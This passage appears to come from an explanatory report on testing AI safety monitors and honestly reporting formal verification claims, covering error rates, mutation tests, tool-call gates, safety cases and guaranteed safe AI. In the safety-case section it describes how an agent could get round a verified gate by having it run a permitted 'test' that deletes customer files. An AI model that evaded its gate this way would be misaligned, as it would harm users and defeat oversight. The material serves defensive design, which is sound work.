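Neither stand-in ever blocks a harmless action, so the invariant can't distinguish them from the language models, which do far better. Sending a dangerous action to a human doesn't count as a miss, so if the reviewers approved actions without reading them, more dangerous actions would go through than the miss rate in the table suggests. Yang cautions that the test sets aren't live traffic and that accuracy may differ in production.

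### Testing a runtime check

The first step is to log how often each rule's condition comes true. Suppose a chatbot's monitor has checked 100,000 answers and its log contains these entries:

| Rule | Condition met | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| If the score exceeds 0.9, block the answer. | 412 | 0 |
| If the answer is in Welsh, use the Welsh classifier. | 3 | 0 |
| If the score exceeds 1, shut down. | 0 | 0 |

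A summary showing only the last column would make the three rules look equally reliable. If the logged cases are a random sample, then at 95% confidence the first rule could fail in up to 0.7% of cases and the second in up to 63%. There is no evidence about the third rule.

The next step is to inject known violations, especially for rules whose conditions are rarely met. These should enter the system where real violations would. Passing a score of 0.95 directly to the blocking code tests only that code, while asking the chatbot a question that should lead to a forbidden answer also tests the scorer and the connections in between. Tests of dangerous actions should run in an isolated copy of the system. Injected cases need a label in the log so that nobody counts them as real events. They also help estimate the miss rate, but only for the kinds of violation that were injected.

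Finally, the developers should report both error rates, with the number of cases behind each. An operator can also use the two rates to estimate the workload. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the rates for Claude Opus 4.8 in the table carry over to real use. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 would be dangerous, and the layer would catch about 95 of them. It would also raise about 1,700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real.

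## Reporting a verified property so that readers can judge it

Readers need to know what a proof covers, just as they need to know how many cases an error rate is based on. It may be worth proving that a risk score lies between 0 and 1, but a company misleads readers when it lists that theorem as evidence that its monitor catches harmful answers.

### What trivial properties are good for

Engineers have good reasons to prove things that look obvious. If somebody removes the logistic function next year to make the monitor faster, the range theorem will fail, and the developers will learn about the mistake before their customers do. The next programmer can also see from the postcondition that a blocking threshold of 50 makes no sense. A comment could explain that too, but programmers can change the code without updating the comment.

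An obvious fact can also help prove a less obvious one. For example, Eslamimehr's limit on a running total of risk depends on each event contributing between 0 and 1, which a theorem about the range of the scores helps to establish.

Checking obvious facts can also expose faults in the tools. In the Dafny program that set a variable to 3 and then printed 2, a runtime check that the variable equalled 3 would have failed immediately. A proof about the compiled program can also detect such compiler bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as one reason for verifying machine code directly.

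Trying to write properties down can be useful whether or not anyone reviews the resulting theorems. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude formalize one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed real bugs.

These are good reasons to prove trivial properties, but they apply equally to a monitor that scores every answer 0, because its developers would also want to catch regressions and compiler bugs. So they give no reason to count the range theorem as evidence that a monitor recognises harm. If the theorem is used as a lemma, the larger result already includes its value, and listing both counts it twice.

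### Wording that inflates a result

Counting theorems can easily make a small result look large. "The score is at least 0" and "the score is at most 1" are two theorems, and stating them separately for answers in each of 50 languages makes 100 theorems with no added content. The 302 checks on Huang and colleagues' security ratings tested only four properties.

"100% verified" usually means the verifier proved every statement somebody gave it. If it proved nine out of ten, deleting the unproved one raises the figure from 90% to 100%.

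Line counts are even less useful, because making a proof longer doesn't make its theorem stronger. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that Google DeepMind's AI agents had written over three million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal. The technical paper on the project, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), puts the figure at about 6.5 million. More usefully, the paper also reports that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. A mistake in those lines could make the result meaningless, so a reviewer should start with them.

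A headline can also describe a larger subject than the theorem covers. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a program that uses Signal's code for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not Signal's whole code library. The result is still impressive, but "Signal is verified" would overstate it.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the system and its verified properties. When proofs took years, readers could reasonably assume that researchers hadn't picked trivial properties, because their reputations depended on the work and other experts examined it. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps 1,000. Nobody can examine all of it as closely as people examined seL4.

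Both claims in this table are invented, but they use common kinds of exaggeration.

| Invented claim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "Our safety monitor is 100% verified, with all 1,204 proof obligations passed." | "We proved that the scoring function returns a number between 0 and 1 for every answer. We have not proved that harmful answers get high scores. In tests, 12 of 200 harmful answers scored below the blocking threshold." |
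| "Our AI agent is mathematically proven never to take an unauthorised action." | "We proved that the gate between the agent and its tools executes only calls on a list of permitted actions. The proof doesn't cover the language model, the choice of permitted actions, or anything the agent does without using the gate." |

The second claim describes a proof about a wrapper as a proof about the AI. The proof would still hold if the company replaced its language model with one that tried to delete everything. That is a strength of the wrapper, but it also means the proof gives no information about the model.

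### A one-page report

A short standard form makes these exaggerations harder. The example below is for the tool-call gate and the ten mutants described earlier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property in plain words | The gate never executes a tool call that isn't on the list of permitted actions. |
| Subject | The gate's source code, in one exact version. |
| Assumptions | The list doesn't change between the check and the execution. No other program can alter the gate's memory. |
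| A system that would fail | A gate that executes forbidden calls without logging them. |
| Vacuity results | The agent can propose permitted and forbidden calls. In one run, the gate executes a permitted call and refuses a forbidden one. |
| Mutation results | The property catches 3 of 10 mutants. Of the survivors, two miscount steps, three change the logging (one of them harmlessly), one refuses every call, and one has "delete all files" on the permitted list. A gate that does nothing also passes. |
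| Not covered | Whether the permitted actions are safe, whether the gate lets useful work through, whether the log is right, and whether the agent has another way to act. |

The row about mutants should describe the survivors, because "3 of 10" alone makes the result look worse than it is. Most of the survivors have faults that this property was not meant to catch. The survivor with "delete all files" on its list deserves attention, because a reader may have assumed that the proof excluded it.

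Authors should fill in the first four rows before anyone starts the proof, so that they notice if the statement changes along the way. If nobody has run a vacuity check, they should write that in the row instead of dropping it.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a similar record that software can read, with fields for the property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which ties the claim to one exact version. The hash would be a good addition to the "subject" row above. But the record has no field for a system that would fail, so someone could fill in all six fields correctly for a tautology.

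Zhao calls such a record a Formal Safety Assertion, although it need not contain a proof. In the example, an image classifier was right 85% of the time under a particular attack. This is a test result, but the word "formal" could lead a reader to mistake it for a guarantee.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The proofs that Anthropic and the company Theorem announced in October 2026 are a good example of a large claim with a clear scope. They concern 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Each library has small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property that Claude proved for 239 of these entry points:

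*For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Leip notes that Anthropic pointed out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different version of the standard C library. The proofs therefore don't cover the machine code on a typical laptop.

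The main safeguard against empty proofs was that Anthropic and Theorem derived the properties from the expected outcomes of existing tests. Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof assistant's kernel checked them against those properties, so Claude could not get a proof accepted by proving something weaker. The bugs that Claude had to patch are also better evidence than mutants would be that the properties rule out behavior worth excluding. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs it could not prove, which lets outsiders look for a pattern in what the method missed.

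These safeguards don't guarantee that all 239 results are informative. A test program that rejected every input before calling the library would satisfy the property no matter what the library contained. Fuzzers usually record which lines of code an input reaches, so one could check for this with the inputs OSS-Fuzz already has.

Leip describes a proof about an x86 program. The proof has a similar gap, which the announcement discloses. The theorem specifies how every run ends once it reaches the program's main function, but it allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up. A program that always crashed during start-up would therefore satisfy the requirement on how runs end. One ordinary run that reaches the main function, on the processor model the proof assumes, is enough to show that the program doesn't always crash during start-up.

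A no-crash property also allows a library to give wrong answers. An image library could return a black square for every picture, and a library that checks digital signatures could accept every forgery. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, and a proof that rules out only those failures will miss them too.

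Press coverage of the project shows how easily a claim's scope gets lost. The full headline of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) says that the proofs "verify 123 open source libraries", though the article's summary correctly refers to security properties of compiled code. EconoTimes included the scope in a shorter headline, which mentioned "no-crash proofs" and "239 fuzz-test entry points".

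### From a property to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Safety engineers build such arguments for systems whose failure could kill people, and a proof can support one step of the argument. Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent won't delete a customer's files. Its argument might have four steps:

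1. The gate executes only permitted calls.
2. The agent can affect the customer's files only through the gate.
3. No permitted call can delete the customer's files.
4. The gate in use is the version that the developers verified.

The proof establishes only step 1. Step 2 requires a review of the agent's access rights and serious attempts to bypass the gate. Comparing hashes can establish most of step 4.

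Step 3 connects the property to the harm, and it can easily be false. Suppose the list includes a call that runs a project's tests. The agent can write a "test" that deletes the files and then ask the gate to run it. The gate has executed only a permitted call, so the theorem is still true, but the files are gone. Extending the proof of step 1 from the source code to the machine code would not prevent this. The company needs to run the tests in an isolated copy of the project or take that call off the list.

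Zhao wants to assemble safety cases automatically and block any release that doesn't meet a policy. This would help keep the safety case up to date, since AI developers may release new models every week. But a broad label on a narrow check could then go unnoticed for a long time. In one of Zhao's examples, a system that answers questions from documents counts as "truthful" if its data have a certificate of accuracy and it usually retrieves the right documents. A chatbot could meet both conditions and still contradict the documents it retrieved.

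A report that combines evidence also needs to justify how it does so. Zhao considers two classifiers that vote, one right on 80% of attacked images and the other on 60%, and suggests 60% as a conservative figure for the pair. But both may be right on as few as 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 40% of the images, and a pair that answers only when the two agree would then be right on only that many.

### Guaranteed safe AI

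Some researchers want proofs to cover much more of the safety case, including the link between the verified property and harm. Their approach, known as guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI's actions will meet the specification. The AI can write the proof itself.

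*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann) sets out the current plan for a programme of this kind at ARIA, a British government research agency. One aim is to use neural networks to control physical systems such as power grids. Proving directly that such a network keeps a grid stable may be impossible in practice. Instead, an AI could search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies stability and is much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number, somewhat like energy, that falls as the system moves towards its resting state.

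Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Proponents reply that physicists know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. The critics answer that nobody can work out in detail how water freezes from the fundamental laws alone. Engineers use experiments to choose their approximations, and they add large margins for effects they can't model.

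Engineers can measure the margins of a bridge or a power grid, use them as assumptions in a proof, and monitor them with sensors. Ammann's plan includes such monitoring to detect when observations no longer fit the model. Nobody has a comparable list of what to measure for an AI that can act anywhere.

The specification may be harder still. A proof can show that a program never reads outside its buffers, because the program's code and the machine it runs on determine whether that happens. Proving that the program never harms anything else would require a description of every other system it might reach. For example, an agent could send a series of ordinary queries to somebody else's database and trigger an undiscovered bug. The difficulty is worse in biology, where a proof that a piece of synthetic DNA is harmless would need a model of everything it could do in a human body.

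Proponents can partly answer this by pointing out that they don't need to verify arbitrary software. They can design systems to be easy to verify, starting with the software and hardware that an attacker would target. Critics agree that this would be useful but note that a dangerous AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

ARIA's programme has moved towards the narrower goal. In early 2024, it aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann writes that timely international agreement has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof, because AI progressed faster than expected. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications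 and assumptions, and the programme is funding ways for people to audit these by looking for counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

The proofs of 2026 support the proponents' prediction that AI would make verification much cheaper. They give less support to the idea that people can specify harm in general, since crashes and leaked encryption keys are unusually easy to define. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. One way to write this is

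P(harm if the AI acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable increase in risk. An AI that does nothing always passes, because the difference is then 0, so this specification also needs a usefulness requirement beside it.
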